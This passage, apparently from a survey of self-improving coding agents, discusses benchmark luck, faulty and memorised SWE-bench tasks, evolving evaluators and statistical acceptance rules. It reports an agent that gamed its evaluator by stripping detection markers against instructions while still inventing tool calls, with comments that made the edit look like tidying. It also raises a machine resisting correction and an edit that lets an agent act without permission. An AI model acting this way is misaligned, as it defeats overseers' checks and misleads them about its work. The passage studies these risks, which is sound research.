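*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but changes what the parent sees before it modifies itself. Earlier systems usually showed the parent the record of one failed task. The new system adds two kinds of comparison. In one, the parent sees its own records on two tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In the other, it sees how an agent from a different line handled a task the parent failed, and tries to work out what that agent did better, without copying its code. Both comparisons use existing records, so they require no extra tests.

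A simplified model shows why this might help. Suppose a task depends on ten features of an agent, one of which is faulty. If the agent fails the task and picks one of the ten to repair at random, it has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only three of those features, including the faulty one, picking from those three raises the chance to 33 percent.

Liu and colleagues proved that, in their model, comparison always raises the chance of a repair if the evidence is sound. But if the two tasks failed for different reasons, the three shared features may all be working, and the comparison leads the agent away from the fault.

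On the full Polyglot benchmark, the method raised the score of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. These scores are not comparable with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5 percent, which came from a different model and a smaller set of tasks.

### Scoring edits before they run

All these systems have to run an agent to find out whether a change helped. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict the result from the text of the edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate cannot do this, because its distribution for an agent with no test results and no descendants is the same whatever the edit contains.

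Their agent consists of a prompt and a loop that writes a program, tests it and tries again once. Each run of the experiment works as follows:

1. The system makes 96 edits and tests each resulting agent four times on 16 tasks.
2. A language model turns the text of each edit into a long list of numbers, which a random projection reduces to eight.
3. The system fits a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's score from these eight numbers and its parent's score.
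4. In each of 24 rounds, it proposes eight edits, predicts their scores and tests only the most promising one.

The predictions correlate only weakly with the measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, the formula picks the better of two edits about 56 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Darzi and colleagues compared this method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, using the same models, tasks and total number of tests. They simplified the Huxley-Gödel method by testing each new agent on a whole set of tasks instead of one task at a time. The scores are averages over 12 runs on tasks that the search had not used.

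| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Scoring edits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Scoring the edits first gave the higher average each time, even though labelling the first 96 edits used about two thirds of all the tests on Polyglot and 72 percent on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. The comparison counts those tests. In a longer search, labelling could take a smaller share of the tests if the formula stayed accurate. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the two methods may be equally good there.

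Schmidhuber similarly proposed to save time by replacing slow tests with faster proofs of their outcomes. Predicting a test's outcome from the text of an edit is also faster than running the test, and it requires no axioms about the language model or its tasks. However, it assumes that new edits resemble the ones already tested.

Darzi and colleagues still test the edit that their formula prefers, so a wrong prediction wastes a test or passes over a better edit, whereas a Gödel machine installs a rewrite without testing it. Their formula predicts only the edited agent's own score. To predict an edit's long-term value the same way, researchers would need to train the formula on the success of whole clades, and each training example would require many modifications and tests instead of one.

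## What a benchmark score does and does not show

All the self-modifying agents in the last two sections rely on the inference that a higher benchmark score means a better agent. This inference can be wrong if the agent was lucky, if the tasks were faulty or already familiar to the model, or if the agent raised its score without improving at what the benchmark was meant to measure.

### Luck among many agents

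Suppose a search produces 80 equally able agents, each of which solves 20 percent of tasks in the long run. Every agent takes a test of 60 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. About two thirds of the agents will score between 15 and 25 percent. The highest of 80 such scores, however, lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, so the best agent will appear to solve about 32 percent. The search seems to have gained 12 points although no agent has improved. This error is called selection noise, and it grows with the number of agents compared.

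Selection noise cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench. With 200 tasks and a true rate of 20 percent, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a score of 50 percent is more than ten standard errors above the true rate. The chance that any of the 80 agents in the example would exceed the 40 percent threshold for the larger test is below 1 percent. Even if the highest-scoring agent were given the larger test anyway, it would solve about 28 of the remaining 140 tasks, lowering its overall score to about 24 percent.

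The last few points may still be due to luck. For an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error on 200 tasks is 3.5 points. If five equally good agents took this test, the best score would on average be about 4 points above their true rate.

The choice of parents is more vulnerable to luck because it often depends on only 60 tasks. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, a childless agent that scores 32 percent by luck is three times as likely to become the next parent as an equally able one that scores 20 percent, and eight times as likely as one that scores 10 percent. The formula limits this advantage, since two working children reduce the lucky agent's weight to that of a childless agent that scores 20 percent. But testing those children will already have cost about $700.

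A search can also rank agents by a cautious estimate instead of the raw score. Iacob and colleagues use the success rate that an agent exceeds with 95 percent probability given its results, assuming all rates were equally likely before testing. This estimate is 24 percent for an agent that solved 20 of 60 tasks and 25 percent for one that solved 60 of 200, so the agent with more tests ranks higher despite its lower raw score. The estimate does not correct for the number of agents compared. That correction requires the formal error control covered in the next section.

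### Faulty tests and familiar tasks

Adding tasks reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for their main result. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select 500 good ones.

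For the audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

- **Narrow tests (35.5 percent)** require details that a correct solution does not need. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
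- **Wide tests (18.8 percent)** check for things the description does not ask for. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.
- **Other faults (5.1 percent)** do not fit either description.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found 82 of them faulty, or 59.4 percent. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faults are more likely in those. Across all 500 tasks, at least 16.4 percent are faulty, and the share could be higher because the rest were not audited.

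OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test problems or their solutions during training. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting its models' scores on it.

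OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark as well.

Contamination is most damaging to comparisons between different models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the starting agent and the best agent both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could draw on the same memorised solutions. Memorisation alone therefore does not explain the gain. It may have contributed, because an agent that makes three attempts is more likely to produce a partly memorised fix than an agent that makes only one.

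The best agent's gains carried over to Polyglot, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues considered less likely to be in the models' training data, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so how much it had memorised is unknown.

Faulty tests lower both agents' scores and can also misdirect the search. When an agent fails because a test is faulty, the search may produce a change meant to fix a problem the agent does not have.

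As agents improve, faulty tests cause a larger share of their failures. If faulty tests make 16 percent of the tasks impossible to pass, they cause a fifth of the failures of an agent that solves 20 percent of the tasks, about a third for an agent that solves 50 percent, and four fifths for one that solves 80 percent.

Small gains on the benchmark are also harder to interpret. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's longer run gained 41 tasks, half the number of tasks with known faults, so part of the gain could come from agents guessing more often what a faulty test expects.

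### A perfect score without the intended ability

A score can also rise because an agent interfered with the measurement. Zhang and colleagues found such a case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinated tool use. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. According to Sakana AI, the agent once invented a record of successful tests and later took it as evidence that its code worked.

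In this experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. Agents were scored from 0 to 2, earning up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool calls and then possibly another for using real tools throughout. The scoring program detected invented calls by checking whether the model's own text contained markers that the system placed in records of real tool use.

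One agent scored 1.67 by inventing fewer tool calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still invented tool calls. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the markers in its records that the scoring program used to detect these calls.

Zhang and colleagues noticed this by examining the modification that led to the perfect score. They had hidden the scoring program's code from the agents because such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. Hiding the code did not prevent cheating, because the agent could still change the records the scoring program used.

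Sakana AI replied that the archive's traceable lineage, which preserves every change, made it possible to catch the cheating quickly, but acknowledged that preventing such attempts needs more work. The lineage lets people compare an agent with its parent and see exactly what changed in the code. However, a human still has to read the change and understand how it affects the score.

In this case, the researchers knew the scoring program and had only two modifications to examine. The code comments described the change as a move to a more structured record, so another reader could have mistaken it for routine tidying. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification may make agents' code increasingly complex and hard to interpret. If that happens, inspection would become less reliable as the search continues.

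The lineage also does not correct a false score during the search, so the search can keep using that score to choose parents unless someone intervenes. Finding one false score does not show how many others went unnoticed.

The score alone cannot establish whether the agent that scored 1.67 is honest. Its ancestors' strategies included deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. This keeps the agent from relying on false results later, but it also removes the text that the scoring program looks for. Zhang and colleagues had to read the 1.67 agent's code to judge it honest.

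### Changing the evaluator during the search

If the evaluator is fixed, a long search has time to find its weaknesses. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised, can improve its evaluators along with its agents. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

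The method also applies to tasks that have no benchmark. For example, nobody has an automatic test for the quality of a new scientific paper, but researchers can test an automated reviewer against past accept and reject decisions, then use it to score an agent that writes papers.

The search consists of periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of all the agents.
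2. Meanwhile, the search modifies evaluators too, and tests them on a ground-truth anchor. This is a fixed set of cases whose correct verdicts come from people or from running code.
3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the evaluators' cautious estimates on the anchor. It replaces the current evaluator only if another one has a higher estimate.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and all other test results.
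5. The new evaluator grades earlier work again when the search returns to the agent that produced it.

Erasing the old scores when the evaluator is replaced prevents unfair comparisons. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 60 percent of writer A's papers, and its stricter replacement accepts 40 percent of writer B's. If the search kept both scores, A would rank higher even if B wrote better papers. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator barely changed the agents' ranking.

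The evaluator stays the same within an epoch, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents still applies. Each epoch ends when the total number of evaluations has doubled since the previous epoch ended, so regrading takes at most twice the search's evaluation budget in total.

An evaluator's accuracy on the anchor can still fall slightly. If every estimate lies within η of the true accuracy Q, then

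Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η

With errors of up to 3 points, a replacement could be up to 6 points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. If the system tests every evaluator on the whole anchor and compares the exact results, each replacement must raise accuracy.

### What the changing evaluator achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared their method with hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule and a fixed evaluator. The table gives the best agent from each search.

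| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | Share of 28 unused tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (programming) | Share of 166 unused tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Average acceptance by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing mathematical proofs | Average grade from three automated graders (0 to 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 |

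The gains in programming amount to two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, with one search per method. Chance could explain both.

In the programming searches, an evolving code reviewer gave each agent an additional score. But the reviewers in use before the best DeepSWE agent appeared accepted nearly all code, including most of the code that failed the benchmark's tests. Their verdicts are therefore unlikely to explain the agent's advantage. Developing a reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83 percent of the accepted code changes affected code shared by the reviewer and the programming agent, or changed both of them.

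The last reviewer accepted only 21 percent of failing solutions, while earlier reviewers accepted 82 to 100 percent. But it also accepted only 35 percent of passing solutions. It came into use after the search had produced its best programming agent.

The improvement in paper writing is much larger, and it remains at 38.8 percent when both searches use about the same amount of computation. But the score depends heavily on the reviewer. The four automated reviewers accepted between 5 and 86 percent of the same 100 papers by the best writer. No human expert judged the papers, so the experiment shows that the writer satisfied more automated reviewers, not that its papers were scientifically better.

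The proof results raise a similar problem because one of the three graders came from the same search as the best prover. Without that grader, the prover's average falls to 4.03, just below the 4.08 of a human-designed prover. The prover still beats the 3.60 from the search with a fixed evaluator, but finding it took about four times as much computation.

The clearest case for replacing evaluators comes from a separate paper-writing experiment. With a fixed reviewer, the search ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers were all accepted, so the reviewer's decisions could no longer be used to identify a better writer. With replacement, the search's own reviewer still accepted about 90 percent of papers. Replacing the reviewer left some room for improvement but did not stop the writer from adapting to the reviewer.

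Iacob and colleagues also addressed the reviewers' preference for machine-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45 percent of human-written test papers and 64 and 86 percent of those by two automated writers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore collected papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the human-written papers and 29 to 31 percent of the machine-written ones.

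Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the other reviewer. Iacob and colleagues interpret the similar acceptance rates as better calibration. This interpretation is correct only if the machine-written papers were about as good as the human-written ones, which nobody checked.

### Why a fixed reference is still necessary

Without an anchor, the search could not independently distinguish a better evaluator from a more lenient one. An evaluator that accepts everything gives every agent a perfect score, and rewarding strictness would not help, because an evaluator can be perfectly strict by rejecting everything.

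The formula for choosing reviewers shows how the anchor prevents both outcomes:

score = ½ × (share of good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of collected machine-written papers rejected)

A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0.5, and so does one that rejects everything. A reviewer that judges 80 percent of both kinds of anchor paper correctly and rejects 70 percent of the machine-written papers scores 0.775. It scores higher because the anchor includes both papers that should be accepted and papers that should be rejected.

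The anchor is itself a benchmark and has the same weaknesses. If 50 equally good reviewers each judge 80 percent of papers correctly in the long run, the highest scorer on a set of 100 papers will typically get about 89 percent right by chance. Iacob and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping separate papers for a final test, but that test cannot detect errors in the human decisions that are common to both sets.

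They acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift. A good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but limits them to the distinctions it contains. For evaluators to improve beyond the anchor, the search needs another goal, such as rejecting more machine-written papers, and people have to decide whether that goal is right.

### A valid proof can serve the wrong goal

A proof avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on a sample of tasks. A sorting routine that handles 200 test lists correctly may still fail on the next one. A proof from true axioms can show that the routine sorts every list.

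Even with true axioms, a Gödel machine can make a rewrite that doesn't serve its designer's goal if the utility function misstates that goal. A bad benchmark causes the same problem for an agent validated by tests. Suppose a designer wants a Gödel machine to stop inventing tool calls, and defines utility as the score from the hallucination experiment. A rewrite that removes the markers used to detect invented calls may then have higher utility than continuing to search. If so, the target theorem would be true and its proof valid, and the machine would make the rewrite and go on inventing tool calls.

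The Gödel machine's protection against replacing its utility function with a bogus one would not help here, because the function stays the same and was faulty from the start.

Such a rewrite might be easier to prove useful than a real solution. The scoring program and the code that records tool use are short, so axioms can describe them completely. A real solution depends on how the model behaves in long conversations, and designers have no axioms that fully describe that behavior.

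People can look for a misstated goal in both kinds of system. They can test an agent on a different benchmark or read records of its work, and they can inspect a Gödel machine's utility function and axioms before it starts. Either check can fail, just as expert reviewers missed faults in SWE-bench Verified. A measure may also omit a property, such as the safe behaviour discussed in a later section.

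If people discover an error in the benchmark after an agent has changed itself, they can correct the benchmark and resume from an earlier agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. A Gödel machine may have no earlier version left, and it may resist the correction.

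## Statistical certificates between proof and test

A search that tests many changes will sometimes accept one by luck. A statistical certificate is a test result that bounds the probability of accepting a change that is no improvement. In *SGM*, released in October 2025 and considerably revised since, Wu, Yin and colleagues built an acceptance rule on such certificates and called it the Statistical Gödel Machine. The rule requires evidence from data instead of a proof, and it limits the total probability of error over the machine's lifetime, however many changes the machine considers.

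### From proposal to acceptance

The machine has one current program at any time. Proposed changes to it can come from any source, such as random edits or a language model, because the error bound does not depend on how good the proposals are.

1. Propose a changed program, the candidate.
2. Compare it with the current program on a small sample, and drop it if it looks no better.
3. If it looks promising, fix both programs, the test and a permitted error probability αₖ. Here k is the number of confirmation tests so far, including this one.
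4. Run both programs on fresh data that played no part in producing or choosing the candidate.
5. Replace the current program only if the candidate passes the test. A candidate that is no improvement passes with probability at most αₖ.

Allowing the same error probability every time would not be safe for long. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a useless change, then 20 independent tests of useless changes will pass at least one with a probability of 64 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore start with a total error budget δ and divide it among all future tests. One way is

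αₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these probabilities add up to exactly δ even if the tests never end. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence:

P(the machine ever accepts a change that is no improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = δ

The tests do not have to be independent, and earlier results may influence later proposals, because the limit αₖ applies whatever happened before test k. With δ at 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every accepted change raises the program's true average score.

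A failed confirmation test uses up its share of the budget, but the quick comparison in step 2 uses none of it. The budget therefore lasts longer if the machine starts a confirmation test only for promising candidates.

### What the error bound assumes

A statistical certificate holds only if the objective and the distribution of tasks stay the same and the agent cannot alter the evaluator. A certificate would not have stopped the agent that removed the markers used to detect its invented tool calls, because its score did rise and more tests would have confirmed the increase.

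Fresh data are the hardest condition to meet with a fixed benchmark. Wu and colleagues show that a machine can keep using one pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample from the pool for every test. The certificate then covers only the average score on that pool. An agent can get better at a pool of 500 tasks without getting better at others, so certifying a broader improvement requires new tasks. If the agent's result on each task never varies, running all 500 gives the pool average exactly, and the certificate adds nothing.

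*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) raises a further difficulty for agents in use, since an accepted change may alter the distribution of tasks and situations that the agent meets next. The paper extends the Statistical Gödel Machine's test with a correction for this shift, but does not prove that the error bound still holds.

### How many tasks a certificate needs

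Suppose an agent solves 20 percent of tasks and a change would raise this to 25 percent. The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a real improvement of a given size. If both agents attempt n tasks and their results are independent, a standard approximation gives

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, 0.20 and 0.25. A normally distributed measurement exceeds its mean by more than z_α standard errors with probability α, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent. The table uses a total error budget of 5 percent.

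| Confirmation test | Permitted error | Tasks per agent for 80% power | Power with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | about 1,000 | 51% |
| 10th | 0.030% | about 2,500 | 6% |
| 100th | 0.00030% | about 4,000 | 0.4% |

Even if all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were fresh, the first test would miss this improvement about half the time and the tenth almost always. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, running two agents on 2,500 tasks each for the tenth test would cost about $29,000, more than the entire original run.

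A test can require fewer tasks if it gives both agents the same ones and counts only those on which their results differ. Suppose only the new agent solves 10 percent of all tasks, and only the old one solves another 5 percent. The first test then needs about 440 tasks, the second 640 and the tenth 1,100. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is large enough only for the first test.

Large improvements take far fewer tasks to certify. A rise from 20 to 50 percent, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, needs only about 35 tasks per agent at the first test, but no single change in that run produced a rise that large. A designer who wants to know only whether the final agent is better than the starting one can test both once, on fresh tasks, after the search. That test would certify the combined effect of the changes, but not the effect of any individual change.

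### False acceptances and missed improvements

A stricter test accepts fewer useless changes but misses more useful ones. Wu and colleagues measured both effects in a 40-round simulation, repeated 2,000 times for each setting. Each candidate brought a strong gain, a small gain, no change or a loss. The test compared the candidate with the current program up to 512 times, and each comparison was a win or a loss. A gain of 0.10 means the candidate wins 55 percent of the comparisons and loses 45 percent, a difference of 10 points.

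The test works like a series of bets. The machine starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fifth of its current stake on the candidate each time. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The candidate passes if the stake has reached 1/αₖ when the machine checks it. For a useless candidate the bets are fair or worse, so the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. The machine can therefore check the result several times during the test, which would invalidate an ordinary test designed for a fixed sample.

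In the simulation, the kth test had an error level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), and these levels also add up to the 5 percent budget. The first test has an error level of 2.5 percent and requires a stake of 40, which takes 27 wins in 32 comparisons. The tenth requires a stake of 2,200, and even 32 wins in a row are not enough.

| Strong gain | Error level | Runs with a false acceptance | Real improvements accepted per run |
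|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 5.36 |
| 0.25 | 5% shared by all tests | 0.15% | 5.03 |
| 0.10 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 1.30 |
| 0.10 | 5% shared by all tests | 0.15% | 0.32 |

The shared budget made the machine miss few improvements when gains were large, but when gains were small, it missed three quarters of those it would otherwise have accepted. Nearly all the false acceptances the budget prevented were of changes with no effect. With a 5 percent level for every test, the machine accepted a harmful change in only one run in 2,000 in either setting shown, so the extra strictness added very little safety here.

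A better test would recover some of the missed improvements. For a gain of 0.10, the betting test has a power of 4.6 percent at the tenth confirmation, while the best possible test with 512 comparisons would have 14.6 percent. To exceed that power, the machine needs more data or a larger budget.

Some protection against luck is still worthwhile. In another experiment, the machine adjusted a numerical integration program by changing how finely it divides the interval. At one accuracy setting, 76.5 percent of the runs accepted a harmful change when the machine relied on the quick comparison alone. When it also had to confirm changes on fresh tasks, no run did, whether or not the tests shared a budget.

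There is little evidence from real learning systems. The first version of the paper reported certified gains on image classification and a simulated lunar landing, but the revision does not count the CIFAR-10 image results as certified and finds that the plotted lunar landing bounds do not support acceptance. On CIFAR-10, a smaller batch size raised a classifier's accuracy by an average of 2.35 points over 25 pairs of training runs. Accuracy varied by less than a point between runs of the same kind, so the gain was almost certainly real. But a bound that assumes only that each difference lies between −100 and 100 points subtracts about 43 points from the average at an error level of 10 percent. Certificates that assume little about the data can therefore miss even obvious improvements. The revision adds a short image classification run on ImageNet-100, limited to two confirmation tests, in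 which the machine accepted one change and then rejected another.

Coding agents show the same problem. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) required each change to improve results enough on tasks the agent had failed, without altering results too much on tasks it had solved. They generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data science problems. A separate audit estimated that between 26 and 39 percent of the changes met these requirements, depending on how the agent produced them. The 48-task validation test accepted two of the 288 changes.

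The audit's percentages are uncertain, since a change could meet the target by luck. But further runs confirmed one missed improvement. During validation, this change had contributed an estimated 14.6 points to the overall score through tasks that the agent had previously failed, with a lower bound of 3.8 points. The test rejected the change because the lower bound was below the 5-point target. The new runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks.

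Sengupta acknowledges that his version of the test may reject every change indefinitely. He left it out of his SWE-bench experiments because it took too long to run.

Missed improvements also become more common the longer a machine runs. Wu and colleagues proved that, in the setting of their simulation, the machine will accept only finitely many changes if every test has the same maximum size and the error levels add up to a finite total. This holds even if the machine runs forever and good proposals keep coming, so the tests have to get larger for improvement to continue. Cai and colleagues found that testing also becomes more demanding near a perfect score, where only small gains remain. In the worst case, the number of test runs that any reliable rule needs grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

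A designer could relax the rule and accept any candidate that is at most slightly worse than the current program. This would allow changes that help only in combination with later ones, but the losses could add up. If each accepted change may lower the score by 1 point, 20 changes may lower it by 20 points, even if every test result is correct.

### When an agent can become too many programs

Wang and colleagues analyzed agents that learn from limited data. They showed that whether an agent can safely keep using the same data, instead of collecting fresh data, depends on the set of programs it could turn into under its own acceptance rule. They call this set the policy-reachable envelope.

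They gauge the set's size by its capacity, using a standard measure, the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a program to match every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. For the polynomials in the earlier example, it is the degree plus one.

Wang and colleagues proved that a general learning guarantee exists if and only if the capacity of the whole reachable set is finite. The guarantee is that a stated number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal program in the set, whatever distribution the examples come from. If the capacity is unlimited, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution, because there are always sets of that many examples that some reachable program could fit even if the labels were random.

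Limiting each version of the agent separately does not limit the capacity of its reachable set, the programs it can turn into. An agent that consists of one fixed program at any moment has zero capacity at that moment, but if it can turn into any program, its reachable set has unlimited capacity. A coding agent can enlarge its reachable set by adding a memory, a planner or a library of templates, even though each addition raises its test score.

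Their proposed rule, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

- measured error of the new program ≤ measured error of the old program − (2ε + τ)
- every program the changed learner can choose belongs to a set, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K

Here τ is the improvement the designer wants to guarantee, and ε is large enough that, with high probability, every program in the fixed set has a measured error within ε of its true error. When this holds, the new program's true error is at most its measured error plus ε. That sum is at most the old program's measured error minus both ε and τ, which is at most the old program's true error minus τ.

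Because the margin covers every program in the set, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of proposed changes. The designer must fix the set and the margins before looking at those data. The number of changes the agent can accept is limited. If the error starts at 80 percent, no program in the set has an error below 50 percent, and τ is 1 point, the agent can accept at most 30 changes.

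The price of reusing data is a larger margin. A simpler calculation for a finite set of N programs shows how large. With n validation tasks and an error probability of 5 percent,

ε = √( ln(2N/0.05) / (2n) )

The rule can accept a measured gain of 5 points only if ε is at most 2.5 points, even if τ is 0. Reaching that ε takes about 8,500 tasks with 1,000 possible programs, and about 560,000 tasks if the agent may write any 1,000 bits of code (about 125 characters).

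These figures are for the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better on new cases than such bounds predict, so an agent without a capacity limit loses a guarantee but does not necessarily perform worse. They also note that practical estimates of capacity may be too cautious, or hard to maintain when an agent changes several parts of itself at once.

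The acceptance rule must also remain effective when the agent can edit it, since the agent may find it useful to remove the capacity limit. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the rule either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to safeguard the rule itself.

### One objective on one distribution of tasks

A statistical certificate and a target theorem make different claims about a change, even when both are correct.

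| | Statistical certificate | Target theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The average scores of two fixed programs | Switching now and continuing to search |
| Later self-modifications | Left out | Part of the utility on both sides |
| What it relies on | A representative sample of tasks | True axioms about the machine and its environment |
| Probability of error | At most δ in total | Zero if the axioms and observations are true |

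A certificate makes a narrower claim than a proof, so it can be used where a proof fails. In the earlier example, a Gödel machine needed an axiom about how many future tasks involve large collections of code to justify the code search tool, while a certificate needs only a sample of tasks. If half of the sampled tasks involve large collections, the average gain is 2.5 points, and a big enough test will detect it even if nobody knows why the tool helps. But if users later bring mostly small collections, the tool will do harm, even though the certificate will still be correct about the old mixture of tasks.

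The certificate also doesn't measure how a change affects later improvement. A candidate that doubles an agent's score but removes its ability to modify itself would pass easily. A change that lowers the score at first would fail, even if it made much better descendants possible. Iteration 4 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run may have produced such a change. The Global Optimality Theorem covers these long-term effects because the target theorem includes them.

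A designer could try to certify long-term value directly by choosing a different objective, such as the score of the best agent that a search finds when it starts from the changed program. Each observation would require a complete search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, so even 35 observations for each of two programs would cost about $1.5 million.

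## Which safety properties are lost when changes are only tested

A statistical certificate or a benchmark result describes an agent's score. The Gödel machine's proof requirement also offered safety protections, if its axioms were true. Agents that test their changes rely on other means for those protections.

| Protection | Gödel machine | Agents that test their changes | Has the proof-based version ever existed? |
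|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a change runs | A candidate remains data until a proof succeeds | A change has to run before anyone can judge it | Yes, for ordinary programs with a formal specification |
| Coverage of untested situations | Every situation that the axioms allow | Situations similar to the tests | Yes, for the same programs |
| Preservation of the goal | The present utility function judges any change to itself | The benchmark stays outside the agent's code | Only on paper |
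| Protection of later changes | Their effects count in the target theorem | Each later change gets its own test | Only on paper, and incompletely |

**A tested change runs before it is approved.** If an edit makes an agent delete the files it should repair, a test reveals this only after the files are gone. The loss matters little in an isolated copy, but it is serious on a company's server. A Gödel machine would not run the edit if its axioms described the files and its utility function gave them value.

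Passing tests does not guarantee that a modified agent will stay safe in situations the tests don't cover. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks its permission before every protected action. An edit saves time by making the agent remember the result and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. The edited agent passes every test in less time. The service then introduces delegated permission. When someone withdraws the original grant, the version number stays the same, so the agent continues to act without permission.

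Requiring a proof would prevent this only if the axioms were suitable. If the axioms stated that permission never changes without a new version number, a Gödel machine could prove the shortcut useful and would later make the same mistake. If they allowed for other ways of losing permission, there might be no such proof, and the machine would keep checking. Either way, the assumption about version numbers would have to appear in the axioms, where a person could question it. A set of tests can depend on the same assumption even if no one has written it down.

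**Preservation of the goal.** The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed benchmark keeps its agents from redefining success, but an agent may have good habits that the benchmark does not measure, such as refusing to write malware. Jenny Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify unintended behaviour over successive generations. A Gödel machine would have the same weakness if its utility function omitted these properties.

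Testing protects later changes only if the tests and safeguards still suit the changed system. In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that an updated controller may move a robot in ways its safety guard was not designed for, and that a revised reset routine may no longer return the robot to a safe starting position. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that constraints verified for one evaluator may fail after someone revises it. Before its first rewrite, a Gödel machine would have to settle whether its checks and safeguards will still work after later changes, but the Löbian obstacle often prevents this.

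### Agents that become less safe as they improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares agents before and after they improved themselves. Nobody had tried to corrupt these agents. The paper calls harmful changes that arise this way "misevolution".

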